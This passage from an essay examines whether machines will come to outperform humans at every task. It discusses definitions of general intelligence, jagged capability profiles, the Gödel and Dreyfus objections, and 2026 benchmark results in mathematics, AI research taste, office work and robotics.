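Genewein and colleagues leave their two thresholds rough because they think of intelligence as a continuum, which two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had defined mathematically in 2007. The Legg–Hutter score of an agent π is

> Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ

The agent π is whatever acts, whether a program or a person. An environment μ is a world that responds to the agent's actions and gives rewards, such as a game of chess with one point for a win. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that simulates it. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one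 with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Σ is the sum of the weighted rewards over every environment a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, but the weights shrink fast enough to keep the total finite.

Nobody can calculate the score, because K can't be calculated in general. Confirming that a 400-bit program is the shortest one for some environment requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which ones. Researchers have written programs that approximate the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, but they are too slow to be practical.

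The score does not compare an agent with humans, and it ignores how much computing power the agent uses. It also gives very little weight to most of what people do. A program that simulated the German client, the court and the law of contract would be enormously long, so translating the contract would count for almost nothing next to a simple guessing game. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) notes that if one averages over all possible problems in this way, AI might already be smarter than any person, which suggests that the average is over the wrong problems. Genewein and colleagues mention the same criticism, that performance across all computable worlds may not matter much in this one. They also note that a program's length depends on the computer it is assumed to run on, which may affect results in practice.

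AIXI has the best possible average performance across environments, but other agents can still beat it in particular ones. For example, a program that always presses the left-hand lever will do better than AIXI in a world where that lever always gives a reward, because AIXI first has to learn that it does.

### Averages, dominance and jagged profiles

Dominance means being better on every task, rather than only on average. The invented scores below, on a scale from 0 to 100, compare a person with two machines on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues use.

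| Ability | Human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 60 | 100 | 65 |
| Reading and writing | 70 | 100 | 75 |
| Mathematics | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 90 | 75 |
| Working memory | 60 | 90 | 65 |
| Storing long-term memories | 80 | 10 | 85 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| Visual processing | 80 | 60 | 85 |
| Auditory processing | 70 | 80 | 75 |
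| Speed | 50 | 100 | 55 |
| **Average** | **66** | **81** | **71** |

System A has by far the highest average, but the human beats it at storing memories and visual processing. Only System B beats the human on all ten abilities, though never by more than five points, and its average is ten points below System A's.

System A's lead over the human also depends on giving all ten abilities equal weight. The human would lead if storing memories counted for more than about 26% of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally. No choice of weights could put the human ahead of System B. A machine that dominates people is better than they are on any weighted average, so the strong thesis, unlike most definitions of AGI, does not depend on how much each ability matters. Majumdar (2026) proves a closely related result in *The Relativity of AGI*. If a critic may choose how often each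 task comes up, the lowest average the critic can force on a machine is its score on its worst task, which is 10 for System A.

Taken literally, though, being "better at every task" is impossible. A careful ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine will ever play it better. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) avoids this problem by allowing ties. It defines a superhuman AGI as one that outperforms a representative human in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and is never judged by experts to play below average. The strong thesis must either allow ties too or count speed and price as part of doing a task better.

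Dominance on ten abilities is also weaker than dominance on every task, because each ability combines many tasks. System B could be five points ahead on visual processing overall and still be worse at finding its way through a maze. GPT-5's performance on visual processing was uneven. It scored four out of ten, all for perceiving and generating images, and got nothing for reasoning about them.

Real models look more like System A, with its jagged profile, than like System B. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a machine with a total score of 90% but zero for storing memories would in effect have amnesia. This was still a problem in the summer of 2026, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared working with AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job", as The Week reports. If a client explains on Monday that "delivery" in the supply contract includes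 unloading the lorry, a human translator will still know this on Thursday, but the machine will need to be told again or given a written record of the conversation.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and doubt that rereading old conversations can replace memory in work that takes weeks. But the strong thesis is about results, and if a machine's notes work, its translation is as good as if it had remembered. Burnell and colleagues would accordingly test a system together with its built-in tools, though they admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

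Jaggedness also appears within a single kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a model that answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. A user who can't tell which tasks the model handles well has to check everything, so a model can be very good on average and still save little time.

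The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call such a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities "strange intelligence". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they argue that an absurd mistake does not show that a machine lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ score does not show that it has broad abilities. Both warnings seem right about intelligence in general, but a machine that reliably makes an absurd mistake on a task people get right does not meet the standard set by the strong thesis, because people are still better at that task.

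### The dispute over a single ladder

Some people who make predictions about AI assume that a mind able to solve very hard problems can also do anything easier. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, argued that the hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other academic field are easier than that one. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his conclusion that AI no longer needs more intelligence to outperform the best humans everywhere, only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Yet no machine can rewire a house, while an electrician who could not state the Riemann hypothesis can. Wang had earlier taken the unevenness of AI's abilities more seriously. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt wrote that there is no clear point at which AI becomes AGI, because its abilities will not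 all arrive together.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that human and machine intelligence cannot be ranked on a single scale. They say human intelligence belongs to a living body that has needs and constantly learns by acting in the world. An AI model has no body or needs, and its internal settings stay fixed while people use it. They say the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute", because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They still accept that AI will outperform nearly everyone at drafting a contract, but say it is hopeless at some things any child can do.

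In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2026) trace many disagreements about AI to a difference over what intelligence is. Realists think intelligence is a single capacity, while pluralists think there are many kinds. The two camps can draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. Realists also tend to fear superintelligence most, while pluralists expect different dangers in different areas.

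In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander defends the realist view of general intelligence against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others. Alexander answers that AI models which are better at translation are usually also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. He cites a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' scores on a given test. He also cites a 2017 parody which argues that no machine can be larger than a human, because size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. The argument fails because a cruise ship is larger than a person even though size has many dimensions. Alexander argues that if AI keeps improving, it will eventually surpass people even at the things it is relatively bad at.

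Alexander is right that having many dimensions does not prevent one thing from exceeding another in all of them. The correlations are weaker evidence, because they show that AI models can be ranked fairly well against each other, as people can, but not that the same ranking works for a mixed group of people and models. The model that is best at remembering a conversation may still be worse at it than a schoolchild. Abilities also do not necessarily improve together. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the total score that Hendrycks and colleagues awarded more than doubled, but the scores for three of the ten abilities (storing memories, retrieving them and speed) did not rise. Later models may have caught up, but researchers would have to show this for each ability.

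The strong thesis requires only that, for each task, someone can tell whether the machine or the person did better, so it does not need the ladder. Comparing two translations, or two rewired houses, does not require a common scale for translators and electricians. Riemer and Peter make such comparisons themselves when they write that AI exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others. Their objection counts against predictions like Wang's, which infer one ability from another, and against any claim that a machine is simply "smarter", but it does not show that machines can't overtake people at every task, one by one.

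### Specialised humans and the no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to the word "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The group, which includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argues that people are not general but specialised in what their ancestors needed to survive. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, seems brilliant next to other humans but is poor at chess compared with the best programs, and writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. People also can't navigate by echolocation, as some animals do. On this view, people feel general because they can't see what they are missing, so a "human-level" machine would not be a general one.

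Hassabis and Musk replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis and Musk are largely describing what a brain could learn without limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what a person can learn in a lifetime. The latter matters more here because the strong thesis compares machines with people as they are.

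Goldfeder and colleagues support their claim that no system can be good at everything with the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. To see how such results work, suppose a learner watches for the sunrise on three mornings and has to predict the fourth. On each morning the sun either rises or does not, which gives 16 possible histories of four mornings. These form eight pairs that match on the first three mornings and differ on the fourth. Whatever the learner predicts, it is right for one history in each pair and wrong for the other. If all 16 histories are equally likely, every prediction method is therefore right exactly half the time, including always expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. In general, as Majumdar puts it, all learning methods have the same expected error when averaged uniformly over every possible problem. A method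 can do better than another on some problems only by doing worse on others.

The theorem assumes that all possible worlds are equally likely, and almost all of those worlds are pure noise. In the real world, regularities tend to continue, so a learner that expects them to will beat one that does not. The Legg–Hutter score also gives far more weight to regular histories, because shorter programs can produce them. A very short program can make the sun rise on a thousand mornings in a row, while most random histories of the same length need about a thousand bits. Under that weighting, some agents do better than others, and the theorem does not apply. The theorem also covers human brains as well as computers. Averaged over all possible problems, Carlsen would do no better than a random guesser, so the theorem gives no reason to think that machines cannot outperform people.

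Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument does not need the theorem. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist with the same energy should beat it. They conclude that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry. This is a reasonable argument for building specialist machines instead of generalist ones, but the strong thesis compares machines with people, whose brains run on about 20 watts. The thesis would be just as true if a different specialist machine did each task, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves suggest combining specialists into larger systems.

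The tasks people do are also a very small part of all possible tasks, and they share a lot of structure. Most take place among solid objects or other people, and many involve language. If people are as specialised as Goldfeder and colleagues think, a machine needs a narrower range of abilities to outperform them.

"Superhuman adaptable intelligence" (SAI), the proposed replacement for AGI, is close to the strong thesis. SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. Its proponents would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, because nobody could ever finish testing every skill. SAI only has to be able to learn to do every human task better than humans, whereas the strong thesis is that machines will actually do so.

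### Who chooses the tasks

If a list of tasks replaces the ladder, somebody still has to decide what goes on the list. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the non-human part of SAI to tasks that have "utility", but they leave it to others to define utility. Majumdar proves that calling a system AGI has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the tasks and how often each comes up. Under his definition, a system that does anything badly can stop counting as AGI after a small change in the mix of tasks. The claim that AI will outperform humans at "every task" is even more sensitive, since adding one task to the list can make it false.

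Some choices in the existing lists of abilities were made for practical reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out bodily skill, write their examples in English and give each ability ten points, which they describe as one of many possible schemes. Burnell and colleagues don't include creativity as a separate faculty because they doubt anyone can measure it objectively. They also report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). If testers keep to what they can score, their lists will probably favour machines, because developers can train a model on almost anything that has a score.

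Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that whoever fixes the definition of AGI also fixes when a company may announce it, which affects share prices and regulation. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence of how much labour machines had replaced. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another researcher might sort them differently, but the disagreement among them is easy to reproduce from the table of thresholds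 above.

A longer list does not always help. OpenAI's "economically valuable work" includes a nanny's job but apparently not the same hours a father spends with his daughter. Anyone who added those hours to the list would have to specify what it means to spend them better than he does, and the father, the daughter and an AI company might all give different answers.

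## The argument that machines can come to do everything better

Someone who has settled on a list of tasks still needs a reason to believe that machines will outperform people at every one of them. The usual reason is an argument with three premises:

1. Whatever a human brain does when it performs a task is physical processing that a machine could also carry out.
2. Human ability is not an upper limit for such a machine.
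3. AI development will in fact continue until machines have overtaken people at every task.

If the first two premises are true, machines could do everything better than humans. The claim that they will do so also requires the third premise, and results from current AI models are mostly evidence about that one.

### Brains as physical machines

Brains are made of cells, which obey the same physical laws as everything else. As far as anyone knows, a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any process that obeys those laws. Genewein and colleagues rely on this assumption when they discuss the limits of machine intelligence. They call it a widely accepted conjecture and name the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter. Bengio defends a version of this assumption when he describes the brain as a biological machine.

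The premise is most secure for tasks whose result is information, because a simulation can produce that result itself. A simulated translator, for example, would produce a real translation. For other tasks the machine also needs a suitable body. A simulated brain could not fold a real towel unless somebody connected it to a pair of hands.

A machine only has to do a task, by whatever method, so it doesn't need to simulate every cell in a brain, which would take an enormous amount of computation. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. The H100, an Nvidia chip that AI companies bought in huge numbers from 2023, performs roughly that many simple operations per second. If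 Carlsmith is about right, hardware stopped being the main obstacle some time ago, and the open question is whether anyone can develop the software.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961) that no machine could be equivalent to a human mind. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

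It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Suppose a formal system F, which is a fixed list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems, covers ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G. If F had a proof of G, F could also prove that this proof exists, and therefore that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So a consistent F has no proof of G, and G is true.

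Lucas reasoned that a computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some system of this kind. The computer can't prove its own G, but a mathematician who follows the steps above can see that G is true. She is therefore not equivalent to that computer or, by the same reasoning, to any other. Penrose inferred that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He looked for it in a future theory of quantum gravity, but nobody has found such a process.

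The standard reply to Lucas, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already given in 1960, is that the mathematician has shown only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can also prove this conditional statement. To assert G itself, she has to know that F is consistent. She may be confident of this for a short list of familiar axioms. But a system that captured everything a human brain might accept as proved would be immensely complicated and might well contain contradictions, since mathematicians make mistakes. Turing had pointed out in 1947 that theorems like Gödel's apply only to machines that never make mistakes.

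Penrose tried to meet this objection in 1994 by considering only conclusions that mathematicians regard as beyond doubt. The philosopher David Chalmers answered a year later that the problem is Penrose's assumption that we can know our own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, so the contradiction doesn't show that we aren't machines.

Even a sound version of Lucas's argument would not refute the strong thesis, because the thesis allows a different machine for each task. Lucas tries to show that for every machine there is a sentence it can't prove, but it does not follow that there is a sentence no machine can prove. If an engineer adds G to the axioms of F, the new machine proves G in one line. The new machine has an unprovable sentence of its own, but another machine can prove that one. At most, the argument would count against a single machine that does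 everything.

Learned networks have made the argument less relevant still. An AI model makes guesses, many of them wrong, rather than deriving theorems from axioms it can never leave. When it works on mathematics, a separate program can reject the bad guesses. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about this way and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. This famous problem therefore has a proof inside a fixed formal system, so solving it required none of the extra insight that Lucas and Penrose attributed to people.

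### Dreyfus on skill and rules

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist of following rules, so programs that follow rules will never have it. For example, a learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor has told her. After ten years she goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the hill, and she could not write down what she is doing. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later wrote that people normally learn this way, depending on rules as beginners and no longer using them once they are experts. A programmer who asks an expert for her rules will therefore get something closer to the rules a beginner uses.

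Dreyfus also thought that rules could not tell a machine what matters in a situation. A rule for picking out the relevant facts needs another rule about when to apply it, and so on. He argued that people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and a familiar world in which some things already stand out.

He was largely right about the programs of his day. The builders of expert systems found that specialists could not state most of what they knew.

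Turing had answered the more general claim in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from the natural laws that govern a body. An experienced driver may follow no rule of conduct when she changes gear, but the laws of physics still govern her nerve cells. Similarly, a machine's circuits can follow exact rules without anyone having written rules for driving.

Neural networks made this possibility practical. Training a network gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers inside it to reduce its errors on examples. A language model could learn when *grundsätzlich* means "as a rule, with exceptions" in a German contract by training on many sentences that contain the word, without being given a rule. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that networks avoid his objection about rules, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do unless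 they shared something like a human body and human needs.

Language models have got much further without bodies than Dreyfus's doubt would suggest. His argument has held up better for physical skills. Machines are still far behind people there, but that doesn't mean they can't catch up.

### Whether human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argue that nobody could produce a human-like machine by training on data with a realistic amount of computing power. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so they don't deny that such a machine is possible in principle. If their argument is right, learned networks don't overcome Dreyfus's objection after all.

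Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and she can draw error-free examples of situations and of how people might behave in them. She has to find a program of limited size that behaves in a human-like way in new situations, and it need only do so slightly more often than chance. They prove that her problem is NP-hard by showing that anyone who could always solve it efficiently could also efficiently solve a problem already known to be hard. That problem is to distinguish data that some short program fits perfectly from data on which no short program does better than guessing.

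Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient general solution, though nobody has proved it. The known methods quickly become impractical as the problem grows. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^15 steps when n is 50, which an H100 can do in about a second. When n is 300, it needs more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the intractability proof relies on an unjustified assumption about how situations and behaviours are distributed. NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, which can be data constructed to be as difficult as possible. Human behaviour is full of regularities, and nobody has shown that it is among the worst cases. Every learning system also has built-in biases that suit it to some kinds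 of data, and a proof would have to take these into account.

Training neural networks shows how little worst cases can matter. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved around 1990 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples. Engineers can now train networks with billions of adjustable numbers because they only need a good fit to ordinary data, without a guarantee that training will work on every possible dataset.

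Van Rooij and colleagues regard today's models as decoys that look human-like in the cases people happen to try, which is a reasonable warning about unusual situations. But their theorem is about doing slightly better than chance, and language models do far better than chance at giving the sort of reply a person might give. The strong thesis also doesn't require human-like behaviour, since a machine can do a task better than people in a completely different way, as a pocket calculator does with long division.

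### Why human ability is not a ceiling

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems which suggest that a machine matching people at some task would soon surpass them. It can take in and put out information faster than a person. With more hardware, it can think faster or follow many lines of thought at once. Its working memory can be far larger. It can move to a better computer. Engineers can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and identical copies can share new experience directly.

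The last two advantages differ most from anything people have. If one copy of a legal translation system learns how a Stuttgart court interprets a certain clause, every other copy could have that knowledge the same evening. A senior translator, by contrast, spends years teaching an apprentice what she knows, and much of it is lost when she retires.

Running such a system should also become cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and more efficient programs cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. They don't treat the trend as guaranteed, and the most advanced models may need much more computing power than today's.

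These advantages don't help equally with every task. Ten thousand copies of a model that misreads *grundsätzlich* will all make the same mistake, whereas ten thousand human translators would catch some of each other's errors. Brains may also have some advantages over machines. Their analogue processing could be more energy-efficient than digital processing. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people had to develop deep, compact concepts because they can exchange information only slowly, and that machines, which can exchange it quickly, may never form them. Genewein and colleagues reply that models seem to pick up many human concepts from human text, though they are unsure whether this is enough.

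Proponents of this argument also concede that no machine will be all-powerful. The speed of light limits how fast a machine can move information, and erasing information takes energy. Building things takes time and materials. Some experiments have to run in real time, because nobody can simulate a living body or an economy precisely enough. Measurements are never perfect, some calculations would take too long on any computer, and no general method can solve some kinds of mathematical problems.

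Almost all of these limits apply to people too, so they can make machines and people equally good at a task but can't make people better at it. For example, neither a doctor nor a superintelligence can learn today how patients on a new drug will be doing in five years. Having to wait for the results reduces the machine's speed advantage without making the doctor faster than the machine.

The way developers train models could impose a different kind of limit, because a model that only imitates people has no obvious way to surpass the best of them. Google DeepMind avoided this problem in Go in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself. It won by 100 games to nil against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method in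 mathematics and programming, where models make their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. It notes that progress in fields such as biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive.

There is good evidence that machines can outperform people at tasks where they get quick feedback on their performance. The evidence is weaker for tasks where only an experienced person can judge the result, or where feedback takes years.

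### Mathematics

Mathematics gives unusually fast and reliable feedback, and machines have improved at it more than at almost anything else. By September 2026, a model had scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the test, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model.

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, is much stronger evidence than a test score, because no human had proved it. Claude had failed at it as recently as August, though Anthropic reports that the attempt yielded a new related result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof he had found with Claude. He started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. The method depends on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge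 found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

The proof is 17 million lines long, and volunteers checked it within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

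This compares the machine with every mathematician who has tried the problem in more than 160 years, and it is hard to think of a tougher comparison. But the surveys described earlier are about unaided machines, and here Alpöge chose the approach and supplied one of the main ideas. It is also unclear whether the task is complete. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true, and for now they know only that this one is.

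ARC-AGI-3 puts players into unfamiliar games whose rules they must work out, so it addresses the objection that mathematics suits machines because its rules are explicit. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 99.9% when the testing software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it had chosen to keep. It can evidently learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but how well it plays depends heavily on the memory that engineers build around it.

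### Research

AI companies are especially keen to automate AI research. Much of that work is programming, which models already do well. The rest, often called research taste, consists of choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of research taste that concerns experiments. They wrote eight new problems in AI research and paid 24 experts to attempt them under the same conditions as the models. A separate AI model wrote all the code, so programming skill could not decide the result. The person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, with up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing time the experts and models needed to reach the same score. A participant who needs 20 hours to reach a score that takes the best expert 40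 hours is twice as efficient as that expert.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 probably beat the experts, though perhaps only slightly. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every fourteen and a half months, with no sign of acceleration.

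Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. They also barred the experts from using AI to design or interpret experiments. A researcher who could consult Opus 5.5 would be harder to outperform, and probably a more realistic comparison.

Research taste also includes deciding which projects are worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. They had researchers score the proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept only the pairs of proposals on which the researchers felt confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers agreed with the resulting preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the models were close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

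Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so their ranking means very little. Baig and colleagues think future models could catch up with the researchers. On 74 pairs of proposals that answered different research questions, Fable 5 already chose the researchers' favourite 69% of the time.

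The test is seriously limited as a measure of who is *better*, because Baig and colleagues count a model as right when it agrees with human researchers. A model with superior judgement would lose points wherever the researchers were wrong. This is unlikely to explain scores near chance, though, unless the researchers' confident preferences were little better than guesses. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* raised another problem. The researchers seem to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used little computing time and could not search the web, so neither side may have shown its best judgement.

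Other tests had similar results. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading models to judge whether the methods in 1,099 machine-learning proposals were sound, and found the models consistently too optimistic. *rTaste* (2026) describes agents that proposed experiments and predicted the outcomes, and reports that they were worse at judging their own proposals. It also cites a risk assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas.

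AI models now do a great deal of research work, sometimes better than experts, but people still mostly decide what to research. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would work. They also report that, by Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

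### Office work and easy questions

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the broadest test of AI on ordinary work. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, wrote realistic examples of them and gave each example to several of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated the results from 1 to 9, as a manager would.

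A rating of 7 means the work is just good enough to use without changes, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better. Across all the models, 60% of results were rated at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and only 27% better than an average worker's.

People are likely to repeat the 60% figure, but the strong thesis depends on the 27%. About a tenth of the results were usable but worse than an average worker's. Somebody could still lose a job to a machine that produces such results, but the machine would not be doing the work better. Comparison with an average worker is also an undemanding test, because the stronger forms of the thesis compare machines with top professionals.

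The figures are averages over old and new models, none later than autumn 2025, so models from late 2026 would surely do better. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate by the lowest standard rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to more than 70% in autumn 2025. Longer tasks were only a little harder for the models. If a task took a person ten times as long, the chance of an acceptable result fell by less than seven percentage points.

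The selection of tasks favoured AI. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out those on which a language model would save at least a tenth of the time. This explains why the models, surprisingly, did best in installation, maintenance and repair, with 69% success, and worst in legal work, with just under 50%. They were tested only on the written part of each job, which is often a small part of a repairer's work but most of a lawyer's.

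If progress continues at the same rate, Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030 at the lowest standard, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow, but the recent acceleration in research tasks makes that label look doubtful. But even a steady trend would take a long time to reach "every" task. They estimate that the failure rate halves roughly every two and a half years, so it would fall from 30% in 2025 to 1% only in about 2038.

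Some of the remaining failures are on questions that a child could answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy to explain, easy for people to answer and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and close variants of a question, the average fell to 85.8%.

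Part of this fall is arithmetic. A model that gets 97% of questions right, and makes its mistakes at random, will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time. People also miscount mugs now and then, and would lose marks under the same rule. The pattern of the errors is more informative. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers came from visual perception, and a machine that has trouble seeing which mug is steaming will struggle to work in a kitchen. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with questions about text, so a company can't fix them just by buying more computing time for the same model.

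### Household and manual work

Nearly all the results so far concern work on a screen, and Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics out of their report. But the strong thesis also covers cleaning, cooking, building and caring for people, which make up a large part of what people do.

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025, teams trained a simulated robot to do 50 household chores. Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak won with a score of 26%, which included credit for partly completed chores. The organisers had supplied 10,000 demonstrations in which people steered the same simulated robot by remote control. The robot's body was therefore good enough for the chores, but the robot lacked the skill to use it.

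Real robots did better on a narrower range of jobs. In *π\*0.6* (November 2025), the company Physical Intelligence described robots that folded laundry in real homes, assembled boxes and made espresso. Letting them learn from their own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled their output on some of the hardest jobs and roughly halved their failures. The same month, the humanoid robot maker Figure reported that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory. That work is much easier than clearing up a stranger's kitchen, because a robot at a fixed factory station handles the same parts in the same place all day.

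These results are about a year old, and robots have probably improved since. But a robot that can fold shirts is far from folding them better and more cheaply than a laundry worker, and even further from rewiring a house.

The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed in the 1980s that it was easier to give computers an adult's performance on intelligence tests than a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. He attributed this to evolution, which had refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for far less time. Learned networks also lack training data for physical tasks. The internet contains trillions of words but hardly any record of how hard a hand should grip a wet glass. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself in a few days, while a physical robot has to practise in real time. Simulation and large fleets of robots can speed this up,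 so the shortage of data seems likely to slow progress rather than prevent it.

### From many tasks to every task

Machines have overtaken people at one task after another, and many people conclude that machines will overtake them at the rest. Past successes are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the remaining tasks have so far been harder for machines, often because feedback is slow, the data don't exist or experts disagree about what a good result is.

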